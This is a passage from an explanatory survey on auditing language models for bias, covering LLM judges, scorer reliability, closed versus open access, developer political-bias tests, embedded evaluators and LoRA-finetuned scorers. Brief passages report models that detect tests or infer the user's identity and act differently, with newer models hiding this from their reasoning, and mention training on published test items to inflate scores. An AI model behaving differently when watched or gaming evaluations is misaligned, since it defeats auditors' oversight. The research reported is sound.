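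Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published more than its competitors did. The criticism is therefore not evidence that Perspective was worse than other closed tools. It is also unclear who would pay for a successor, since they do not estimate the cost.

### Language models as judges

Many auditors now use a general language model as the scorer. Researchers often call it a "judge" when it grades answers and an "annotator" when it labels text. It can apply almost any codebook without special training, but it may score the same text differently from one run to the next.

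Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, define a judge's test-retest reliability as how often it repeats its verdict on the same case with the same instructions. Reliability can be quite high. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), Zhang and Yang had judges from three model families score research proposals repeatedly, and agreement between repeats was 0.86 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

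Results over longer periods are mixed. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) repeated 14 labelling tasks with GPT-4 after six months and found no significant change, with accuracy up by 0.007. But Barrie, Palmer and Spirling reran the same tasks every month and found more variation in proprietary models than among human crowd workers. An open-weight Llama model run on their own machine varied less than the humans.

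A judge can also be consistently wrong. Many judges tend to pick the first answer or the longer one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on pairs of answers, then swapped the order. The weakest judge changed 32% of its verdicts, and MiniMax-M2.7, one of the strongest, changed 14.7%. Adding meaningless padding to an answer also affected the verdicts, though less often for the stronger models.

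Irrelevant remarks in the prompt can have a similar effect. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a distracting remark reduced the accuracy of a GPT-based judge of software tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models factual questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that most people or leading experts preferred a certain answer. No model resisted every kind of hint well, and the most resistant model differed by kind of hint.

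These preferences matter for a bias audit when the feature that affects the judge's scores differs between groups. If a chatbot writes longer answers to men than to women, a judge that favors long answers will rate the answers to men higher even if they are no more helpful. Swapping the order of the answers removes the effect of position but not the effect of length.

### When the judge gets a new version

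Zhang and Yang used three pairs of open-weight models to test what happens when a research team replaces a judge with its successor and changes nothing else. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 seemed somewhat stricter than Gemma 3, but the evidence was weak. In the third pair, the successor, Mistral Small 3.2, gave 93% of the 300 proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-rated 30% changed. The model still wrote specific comments on each proposal and could list defects, so someone who read only its comments would not have noticed the failure.

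The experiment did not test fairness, but each kind of change would affect a bias audit differently. If the new judge scores every text 0.3 points higher, the gap between two groups' average scores stays the same, though the gap between their pass rates at a fixed mark may change. If the new judge ranks the texts differently, the gap in average scores may grow, shrink or reverse. If it gives nearly every text the same score, the groups' averages will hardly differ, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the audited model is fair.

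Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge on a fixed set of texts of known quality before using it. The test takes about 200 calls. In a bias audit, the set would also need enough texts for each group, because an overall average can hide an error that affects only one group. If the judge is proprietary, the auditor has to score the set with the old version before the provider retires it.

### A reversed verdict on political incivility

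In one replication, the choice of scorer reversed a political finding. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, reanalysed about 2,900 tweets by members of the US Congress that people had labelled as civil or uncivil. They asked whether Republicans' tweets were uncivil more often than Democrats', after allowing for chamber and gender. They then replaced the human labels with labels from ten combinations of language model and prompt.

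According to the human labels, Republicans were less uncivil. All ten sets of model labels gave the opposite result, and eight of the differences were statistically significant. The worst combination mislabelled 48% of the tweets, and its errors depended heavily on the author's party. A smaller model finetuned on human labels reproduced the human result. Politicians wrote these tweets, but an auditor who used the same scorers to compare a chatbot's tone towards the two parties could make the same mistake.

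Timoneda and Vallejo Vera then corrected the results with a method called design-based supervised learning. People label a random sample of the texts, and the method uses the differences between their labels and the model's to adjust the estimate for the whole collection. This brought every estimate to within about 0.02 of the human result.

However, the correction made the estimates much less precise. With human labels for all the tweets, the confidence interval was 8 percentage points wide. With human labels for a tenth of them, the corrected interval was 30 points wide for the best model and 46 for the worst. The hand-labelled tenth alone gave an interval of 25 points, and combining three open-weight models did no better than that. In this case the models' labels added nothing to a small human sample, and a poor model made the estimate less precise.

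Some results are less fragile. In a second task, on negative campaign advertisements, the best models gave results close to the human ones. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) repeated its GPT-4.1 scoring with an open classifier, and the main pattern held, though some effects shrank. But the problem also occurs outside political texts. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) had three leading models rate how exposed jobs are to AI, and the average ratings differed by a factor of 3.6. One estimate of the effect on counties was negative and significant with one model's ratings but positive and not significant with another's.

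### Human coders disagree too

Defenders of automated scoring reply that people are inconsistent too, so a model's disagreement with a human label doesn't prove the model is wrong. Eddie Yang (2025) reported low agreement between language models and the original labels in political science, but that could reflect poor labels as well as poor models.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this reply with tasks from 14 political science studies. The three of them and 13 language models independently labelled 100 texts per study, using the same codebooks. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. In the seven tasks where the humans agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and all the models except the oldest scored between 0.47 and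 0.64 against them. In the other seven, the humans averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 against them.

People and models also tended to disagree about the same texts, which suggests that the texts or the codebooks were unclear. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague codebook, agreement among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. The comparison may make the models look somewhat better than they are, because the human coders did not train together or discuss difficult cases, as a professional team would. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera add that Barrie, Palmer and Spirling compared several models with only one pool of crowd workers, and several pools might have varied more.

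The reply is a valid objection to treating every human label as the truth. It does not show that a model is a safe scorer for a bias audit, because overall agreement does not measure how the errors are distributed. Suppose two scorers each label 1,000 harmless answers, 500 about each of two groups, and each wrongly flags 100, so both agree with the human labels 90% of the time. If the first scorer flags 50 in each group, the audit finds no gap. If the second flags 100 in one group and none in the other, the audit finds a gap of 20 percentage points.

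Validation therefore has to measure sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately for each group, on answers from the model under audit. In *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (2023), Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching argued that researchers must validate each task afresh because performance varies so much between tasks. If people label a random sample of answers, the auditor can estimate how they would have labelled the full set. Their judgements may still be wrong, and they may have biases about the same groups. But their saved labels stay the same when a provider updates its model, so the auditor can test every new scorer against the same standard.

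The sample also has to be large. Suppose people label 200 harmless answers about each group, and the scorer wrongly flags ten in each. The estimated false-positive rates are both 5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them is about 4.3 points either way. If 80% of answers are harmless, a difference of 4.3 points would create a false gap of about 3.4 points between the groups.

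## What does closed access hide about the cause of a bias?

An auditor may be able to repeat a bias result without being able to explain it, or the reverse. Facchini could repeat the audit of GPT-4.1 but not explain why the result had changed. xAI has explained that Grok made its remarks about South Africa because someone had altered its system prompt, but nobody can query the system of 14 May 2025 again.

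How to respond to a bias depends on its cause. If the bias comes from the model's training, every product built on that model may share it. If it comes from one sentence in a chatbot's instructions, the provider can delete that sentence the same day, and products that never used the sentence need no repair.

### The model or its surroundings

Michaelov and colleagues use the term "credit assignment problem" for the difficulty of telling which part of a closed system, such as the language model, the system prompt or a filter, produced a behaviour. For example, a system that sends sums to a calculator gets more of them right than its language model would alone, so its score is poor evidence of what the model itself can do.

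The same difficulty arises with bias. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 pairs of applications to a chat product. The product invites only the A version in 100 pairs and only the B version in 40, a gap of 6 percentage points. After an update, it invites only A in 30 pairs and only B in 30, so the gap is gone. The company may have trained the model to ignore names, told it in the system prompt to disregard applicants' ethnicity, or added a filter that deletes names before the model receives the application. All three explanations fit the new results equally well.

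The auditor can run two more tests. In the first, the auditor sends the same applications through the API, where (in this example) the new instruction and filter don't apply. In the second, the auditor uses the chat product but indicates each applicant's group by club membership instead of by name. The table shows the gap, in points, that each explanation predicts.

| What the company changed | Names, chat product | Names, API | Clubs, chat product |
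|---|---|---|---|
| Trained the model to ignore names | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Added an instruction to disregard ethnicity | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Added a filter that deletes names | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The extra tests can distinguish the three explanations only because the example assumes there are no others. A company could produce exactly the same results as the added instruction by training its chat model to disregard ethnicity altogether and leaving the older model on its API. An auditor with the weights could run the chat model without anything the company has added around it. If the gap was still 6 points, the fix would be outside the model.

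Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way around this at present for closed models. A provider could offer the language model alone, as OpenAI once did with GPT-3, or give users more control over the components around it. Without either change, an auditor can still test the complete product, as long as its version stays fixed, but can't infer why it behaves as it does.

For some purposes, an auditor doesn't need to know the cause of a bias. A rejected applicant is no better off if the bias comes from a filter rather than the model's weights. Michaelov and colleagues accept that research on harm should often study the products people actually use, and that a single demonstration of a harmful pattern can matter even if it doesn't generalise. Closed access does more damage when the auditor wants to predict whether the bias will appear elsewhere or whether a fix will last.

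### What the text leaves out

Providers of closed models also withhold information that the model computes for every answer, which Michaelov and colleagues call the information restriction problem. Users usually receive only the output tokens, without the probabilities used to choose them.

Suppose a model would invite the A version of an application with a probability of 80% and the B version with 74%. An auditor who can read the probabilities needs one request for each version. With text alone, the auditor has to ask again and again and count the answers. After 100 requests for each version, the standard error of the difference is

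√(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.74 × 0.26/100) ≈ 0.059, or 5.9 points,

which is about as large as the gap itself. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 3,500 requests for each version. The shortcut works only if the model answers at once, though. If it reasons first, the probability of "yes" depends on the reasoning it happened to produce, and the auditor needs repeated runs again.

An auditor can't rely on asking the model how confident it is, because the number it writes may not match the probability it computed. Some APIs do return probabilities, but not always the ones an auditor needs. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model's text fits the physical world, a researcher would compare the probabilities of "leaves" and "water" as the filling, even if neither is the model's first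 choice. An auditor could test for stereotypes in the same way, by comparing "he" and "she" after a sentence about a nurse. But Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now withdrawn, that gives the probability of any word the user picks. They also know of no closed model that reveals its internal states.

The auditor could instead show the model both sentences and ask which is more natural, but that is a different test. The result depends on how well the model answers questions about language, and a model trained against stereotypes may give the approved answer while still writing "she" more often in its own stories.

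### What each level of access allows

The general argument comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which argued that white-box and "outside-the-box" access allow far more scrutiny than black-box access, and that auditors should always state which kind they had. Black-box access means sending queries and reading outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity, and "outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests. The table applies the argument to a bias audit.

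| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Whether the product treats groups differently in the cases tested | Which component is responsible |
| Token probabilities | How strong the preference is, even where it doesn't change the answer | Which component is responsible |
| Weights | Whether the gap persists without the system prompt and filters, and which internal features influence it | Why training produced it |
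| Training data and development records | Which data, human ratings or decisions could have produced it, and what the company changed on which date | Whether a suspected cause was the real one, unless someone retrains the model without it |

More access is not always better for a particular question. In the example of the vanished gap, the auditor could find the answer at once from a dated list of changes to the model, instructions and filters, without needing the weights.

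Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which cites the 2024 article, extends the argument from the model to the company by calling for evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, and that models may recognise a test. Both points apply to bias. Apollo also argues that a test shortly before release comes too late for some risks, because a model may already have done harm inside the company. This hardly applies to hiring bias, which mainly does harm once employers use the product.

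*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) describes research by Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, which reported in August 2026 that leading models behave differently depending on who they infer is asking. The effects were small on average, but the models were more cautious with employees of AI companies. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had identified the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. A bias auditor who sees only a model's text output therefore can't tell whether a fair answer is the model's normal behaviour or a reaction to the auditor.

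Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that documents aren't enough either. He argues that a million documents can be as little use to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to the staff.

### The developers' own bias tests

Developers have the access that outsiders lack, so their own tests could in principle explain a bias as well as measure it, but their published tests have mostly not explained it. *Teaching Parrots to See Red* (Shieh and Monroe-White, 2025) reviewed ten self-audits by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, which contained 23 evaluations of bias. Fourteen used public benchmarks. Seventeen assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke a biased answer or began from an explicit harm such as hate speech. Such tests miss bias that appears without being prompted. For example, when researchers requested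 a story about a star student who helps a struggling one, a model made John the star and Maria, who had recently moved from Mexico, the struggling student.

Two tests from late 2025 use more everyday requests, but both concern political viewpoints, not whether a model treats people differently by race or gender.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. The grader looks for five faults:

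- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying it
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests, made by combining 150 topics with nine kinds of task. Each pair covers the same task from opposite sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy. A grader judges whether one answer is better or both are similarly helpful, and checks each answer for refusals and for acknowledgement of opposing views.

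| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Main result | GPT-5 models about 30% less biased than GPT-4o and o3 | Even-handed in 94% of pairs (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Prompts | Ten examples | Full set |
| Grader's instructions | Shortened version | Full set |
| Tested models' answers | A few examples | No archive listed |

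OpenAI scored answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The highest scores among its older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o). These figures are hard to interpret on their own, because even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. Strongly charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. Only OpenAI could have done this, because nobody else has the conversations. But that is a share of all answers, including recipes and computer code. If one answer in 200 were about politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 2% of the political ones.

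GPT-5 thinking was both a grader and one of the models tested. OpenAI used its reference answers to check the grader, but doesn't report how often the grader agreed with human raters, or any check with another company's model. It also doesn't explain what produced the 30% improvement. Readers therefore presumably know less about the cause than the company does, and they can't repeat the test to confirm the effect.

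Anthropic's test is much easier to check. *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the documentation for the released files, explains that a pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives the option "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5. The test did not rank Anthropic's own models first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, slightly more than the two Claude models, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

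The score doesn't show which side a model favoured. A model that scores 95% treated about 68 of the 1,350 pairs unevenly, and its score would be the same whether it favoured the left in all 68 or each side in 34. Readers could tell which from saved answers.

Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample that Claude had graded, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Much of this agreement could be chance, because most pairs were even-handed. Two graders who each picked "similarly helpful" at random 90% of the time would agree on 82% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer was neutral but evasive, and Claude did not, so Llama's low score depends partly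 on the grader.

The comparison also shows that the two problems described by Michaelov and colleagues affect developers who test each other's models. Anthropic tested Claude with its latest system prompt, which contained new instructions to be even-handed. It tested Grok 4 and Llama 4 with their own system prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect the result, but gives no score for Claude without one, so the 5-point lead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 over GPT-5 could come from the model, the instructions or both. Because GPT-5 did not return token probabilities, Anthropic had to use GPT-5's written verdicts and could not calibrate the two graders exactly.

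Both companies had an interest in a good result. As Fortune (2025) reported, Anthropic published its test while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". Their interest is a good reason to want tests by outsiders with similar access, though it is not evidence that the numbers are wrong.

### The terms for outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit outside evaluators, after a dispute over what the evaluators may publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators might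 take trade secrets to rivals. Proposed safeguards included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

The companies described their positions more favourably. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). OpenAI said that it removes confidential details but doesn't seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose when it has made large cuts.

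Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish without a veto from the company, but Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

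OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This term would be valuable in any audit because it lets readers at least learn what the evaluator could not examine.

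None of these arrangements appears to cover demographic or political bias. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists its subjects as alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. Apollo's six evaluators will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation. METR's work at Anthropic concerns risk assessments. An evaluator might come across a bias, but the auditors who study hiring or political viewpoints still work from outside.

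### Are the reasons for secrecy good ones?

Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

Developers have a strong commercial reason to keep weights secret, because anyone with a copy could run the model without paying them. They also have a fairly strong one for withholding training data. Unfortunately, the data and human ratings are obvious places to look for the origin of a bias. One person told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risks. But the new arrangements show that companies can let outsiders examine secrets under supervision without publishing them. Casper and colleagues had already proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards for this in 2024.

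Supervised access has its own weaknesses. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that working alongside the staff is a recipe for "cultural capture", and that redactions will be political and commercial rather than technical. Amodei has said that Anthropic could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable, but readers of a redacted report would still have to trust that the company had followed this rule.

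Developers have a good security reason to hide how a filter detects cyberattacks, because the details would help attackers avoid it, but a poor one to hide a system prompt's instructions about job applicants. Anthropic publishes its chatbot's system prompt, including the passage on political even-handedness, which suggests that such disclosure is possible without serious harm.

Another argument for secrecy is that published test questions may end up in a model's training data, and Michaelov and colleagues warn that such overlap can drastically change results. A company could train a model on Anthropic's 1,350 pairs and get an excellent score without making it more even-handed on anything else. This justifies withholding some questions. An auditor could publish half of its questions and compare later models' results on the two halves. A much better result on the published half would suggest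 that a model had learned the test.

OpenAI is not justified in keeping nearly all of its evaluation's questions secret. It designed the evaluation to guide the training of its models as well as to test them. Outsiders therefore cannot check the result, while the company with the strongest motive to improve the score has every question.

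## What do open weights and finetuning fix?

Once an auditor has downloaded an open-weight model, the company that made it can't replace that copy, add a hidden system prompt to it or retire it. Michaelov and colleagues therefore consider open weights sufficient for measuring what a language model does and comparing it with other models.

An auditor can test an open model for bias or use one to score another model's answers. Researchers can also retrain one to find out where a bias comes from.

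### What the auditor still has to fix

A model's answers depend on its weights and on the other files and software used to run them, so a later auditor has to use the same files and software as well as the same weights.

| Component | What can happen if it changes |
|---|---|
| Weight files | The developer uploads a revised model under the old name |
| Tokenizer | The same text reaches the model as different tokens |
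| Chat template | The model receives different text around the same prompt |
| Precision | Rounding shifts the scores of the possible next tokens |
| Inference software and hardware | The machine adds numbers in a different order, which can reverse a near-tie |

A file hash guards against the first problem. It is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one number in the file changes. Two auditors whose hashes match have the same weights. If the hashes differ, the later auditor needs the original file, so Michaelov and colleagues recommend recording the source and date of the download and, where possible, keeping a copy.

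The chat template turns a conversation into the single string of text that the model reads, with markers that show where each message begins. Some templates also insert a default system prompt or today's date. If the template inserts the date, a model audited in March and again in June would read slightly different text each time, unless the auditor set the date by hand.

Precision is the number of bits the software uses for each weight. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so an auditor with a small graphics processor (GPU) may have to choose the lower precision. In preliminary tests for *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), quantization, which lowers the precision, affected models' Political Compass results less than the language, the wording of the instructions or the persona in the prompt did. But a political test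 can't show whether quantization changes the gaps of one or two percentage points that hiring audits often look for.

An auditor who runs a model locally can also remove much of the variation between runs, for example with the software that Thinking Machines Lab used to get 1,000 identical answers.

### A hosted copy and a local copy

Public weights are of little use to an auditor who accesses a model only through a hosting service. In September 2025, Facchini tested DeepSeek-V3.1 through Together AI. Together AI withdrew the model from that service on 14 May 2026, so the September 2026 audit covered only its successor. DeepSeek had published the old model's weights, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware could still have run it.

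A local copy would also have strengthened the comparison between the two DeepSeek models. Facchini could have run both on the same day with the same software, rather than a year apart, and repeated the old model's test several times to measure the noise.

The main obstacle is hardware. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of eight 80-gigabyte GPUs.

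Using an open-weight model doesn't by itself make a test repeatable. In *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) asked four open-weight models for statistics about AI in different countries, to test whether they know less about some regions than others. Hung argues that open weights guarantee reproducibility in a way that proprietary APIs cannot, but the study queried all four models through hosted services. It reached Mistral Large 3 through an alias, mistral-large-latest. It sent a few early queries for Llama 4 Maverick to one service and the rest to another. Some queries for Qwen3-235B went to an endpoint for a version labelled 2507. Hung treats the two Qwen endpoints as serving the same weights, but Alibaba released the 2507 version in July 2025 as an updated model. Other researchers can download the models and repeat the study on fixed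 weights, but they can't be sure of reproducing the published answers.

Most hosts serve the model they advertise. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identified models by their characteristic one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a color". Forty answers were enough to identify the correct model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. Parikh checked 96 endpoints for open models on the gateway OpenRouter, and 92 matched the model they claimed to serve. One of the other four was sold as Llama 4 Maverick but served Google's Gemma 4. Its replies named the model as Gemma 4, and the billed token counts matched Gemma 4's. Another mismatch was consistent with the claimed model running with reasoning turned off, and the remaining two are unexplained.

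Eighteen of the 92 matching endpoints nevertheless gave detectably different answers from other hosts of the same model. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned before almost every answer at 11 of its 15 endpoints, never at three, and 38% of the time at one. Of the 95 endpoints that Parikh could compare with others for the same model, 19 charged for more input tokens than the rest, a sign of added text or a different chat template. If a host withdraws a model and the auditor moves to another host, these differences could look like a change in bias.

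### Low-rank adaptation

People who have a model's weights can also change them by finetuning, which continues the model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as chatbot answers that people have labelled insulting or harmless. Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

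A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, or matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces it with

W + BA

where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix of the same size as W, so the software can add the two. Training changes only B and A, which together contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W.

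The number 16 is the rank. A reduces the 4,096 numbers that reach the matrix to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. This restricts the changes that training can make, but the model can often still learn a single task such as labelling. B usually starts as all zeros, so before training BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did without A and B.

The software also multiplies BA by a scaling factor, α/r, where r is the rank and α is a number the researcher chooses. *xList-Hate* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, used a rank of 8 and an α of 32, which gives a factor of 4. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) adapted a speech-recognition model with a rank of 64 and the same α, which gives 0.5. Someone who loads the right B and A with the wrong α will get a different model, so the record has to include α.

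The trained matrices, called an adapter, are small enough to share easily. If LoRA adapts two such matrices in each of a model's 32 layers, the adapter contains about 8.4 million numbers and takes up 17 megabytes at 16 bits per number. But it works properly only with the base model it was trained on. A variant called QLoRA saves more memory by storing the unchanged base model at 4 bits per weight during training, so anyone using a QLoRA adapter also needs to know the base model's precision.

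### Building a finetuned scoring model

Finetuning lets auditors avoid depending on a proprietary scorer. For example, an auditor testing whether a chatbot is ruder about one political party than another can train a scoring model whose weights never change.

Two coders first use the codebook to label the same sample of the chatbot's answers independently. If they often disagree, the auditor rewrites the unclear rules and the coders label a new sample. Once agreement is good enough, they discuss the remaining disagreements and settle on final labels. The auditor should keep the original labels too, because answers the coders disagreed on are hard cases for any scorer.

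The auditor then sets aside part of the labelled answers as a test set. All answers to the same prompt should go into either the training set or the test set, not both. Otherwise the test set may contain near-copies of training examples, which would make the scorer look more accurate than it is.

The auditor next chooses a base model and records its file hash. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend RoBERTa, a small open model that reads a text and outputs a label directly instead of writing an answer. With fixed software and hardware, it always gives the same text the same label. They report that it still beats much larger generative models on many labelling tasks. An auditor who prefers a generative model can take the same precaution as *xList-Hate*, which started from versions without instruction training so that improvements would come from the labelled examples and not from the developer's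 earlier alignment training.

Researchers usually summarise a scorer's accuracy with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A hit is an insulting answer that the scorer labels insulting. If the scorer gets 80 hits among 100 insulting answers and wrongly labels 20 other answers insulting, its F1 is 160/(160 + 20 + 20) = 0.80.

A single F1 score can be high by chance. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that RoBERTa can score 0.81 in one run and 0.90 in another. They recommend dividing the labelled texts into ten parts, then training on nine and testing on the tenth until each part has been used for testing once. They also recommend repeating this with ten different divisions and reporting the average and spread of the 100 scores.

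Training also depends on the seed, a number that sets the random choices, such as the order of the examples. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), accuracy on one standard language task had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across five seeds (a variance of 18.2), while accuracy on other tasks varied less.

The random seed can affect fairness even when overall accuracy hardly changes. Ginjala and colleagues trained their speech model with six seeds and kept everything else the same. The error rate varied by only 0.04 percentage points on recordings similar to the training data, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The seed with the lowest error rate on the first set did worst on Common Voice.

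Ginjala and colleagues also varied how much the model compresses the audio. In their main test of differences between ethnic groups, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap and compression for 8.3%. Compression mattered more for age and gender, and the seed mattered less when the training set was larger and more varied. Still, a team that trained one model and checked only its overall accuracy could easily have ended up with an unusually unfair one.

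Some measures are much steadier. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measured bias in a model's internal activity, and the results had a standard deviation of 0.003 across three seeds. An auditor can't tell in advance how much the seed will affect the results, so it is best to train several scorers with different seeds, repeat the whole audit with each one and report the range of results.

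The held-out test has to measure the scorer's errors separately for each group, which takes many labels. Even with 1,000 harmless answers per group and a false-positive rate of 5%, the margin of error for the difference in that rate between two groups is 1.9 percentage points. That may be too wide for an audit that looks for gaps of 1 or 2 points.

Finally, the auditor publishes the codebook, labels, code, tokenizer, adapter and the hash of the base model. Other researchers can then run the same scorer on old or new answers. They can also retrain it from the labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera would not expect retraining to produce identical output, but would count the replication as successful if its results fell within a margin set beforehand, such as two standard deviations from the original average.

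### How finetuned scorers compare with proprietary ones

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, trained several open models on about 67,000 texts that language models had labelled, then tested them on four existing hate-speech datasets. Finetuning raised the average F1 score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 70.7% to 78.4%. DeBERTa-v3, with only 184 million parameters, reached about 77.5% and beat OpenAI's moderation service on two of the four datasets. Commercial language models given only instructions still did slightly better overall.

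Commercial models had a larger lead in *SEAHateCheck* (2026), which tested hate-speech detection in Southeast Asian languages. OpenAI's o3 had an F1 score of 89.0% in Indonesian and 87.6% in Vietnamese. Google's open-weight Gemma, one of the better open models, often scored in the mid to high seventies. Several open models performed poorly in Tamil and Tagalog even though the researchers had finetuned them on hate speech from social media.

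There is less evidence on political slant. *HierBias* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Banik and colleagues, in which a finetuned RoBERTa came closest to human labels, while GPT without finetuning had the strongest general agreement. These results don't clearly favour either model. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's test on political incivility is still the clearest result in favour of a finetuned scorer.

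A high score on one dataset is weak evidence that a model will do well on another. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's open safety model, which scored 85.3% on one dataset and 55.5% on another. Within the first dataset, its F1 score was 92.8% for texts about Christians and 63.5% for texts about straight people. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective detected hate speech very poorly in real-world tests, but academic models did even worse.

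The advantage of finetuned open models is that an auditor can measure their errors once and know that the same weights will make the same errors on the same texts next year. They are not reliably more accurate than proprietary models.

A repeatable scorer can still be wrong. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) ran three open models on a single GPU at temperature 0, with a stated precision and a fixed seed for sampling the texts. Under neutral instructions, the models put the share of texts that took a stance against abortion at between 27.9% and 43.9%, when the correct figure was 67.5%. Anyone with the same setup should be able to reproduce this error.

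### Labels made by a proprietary model

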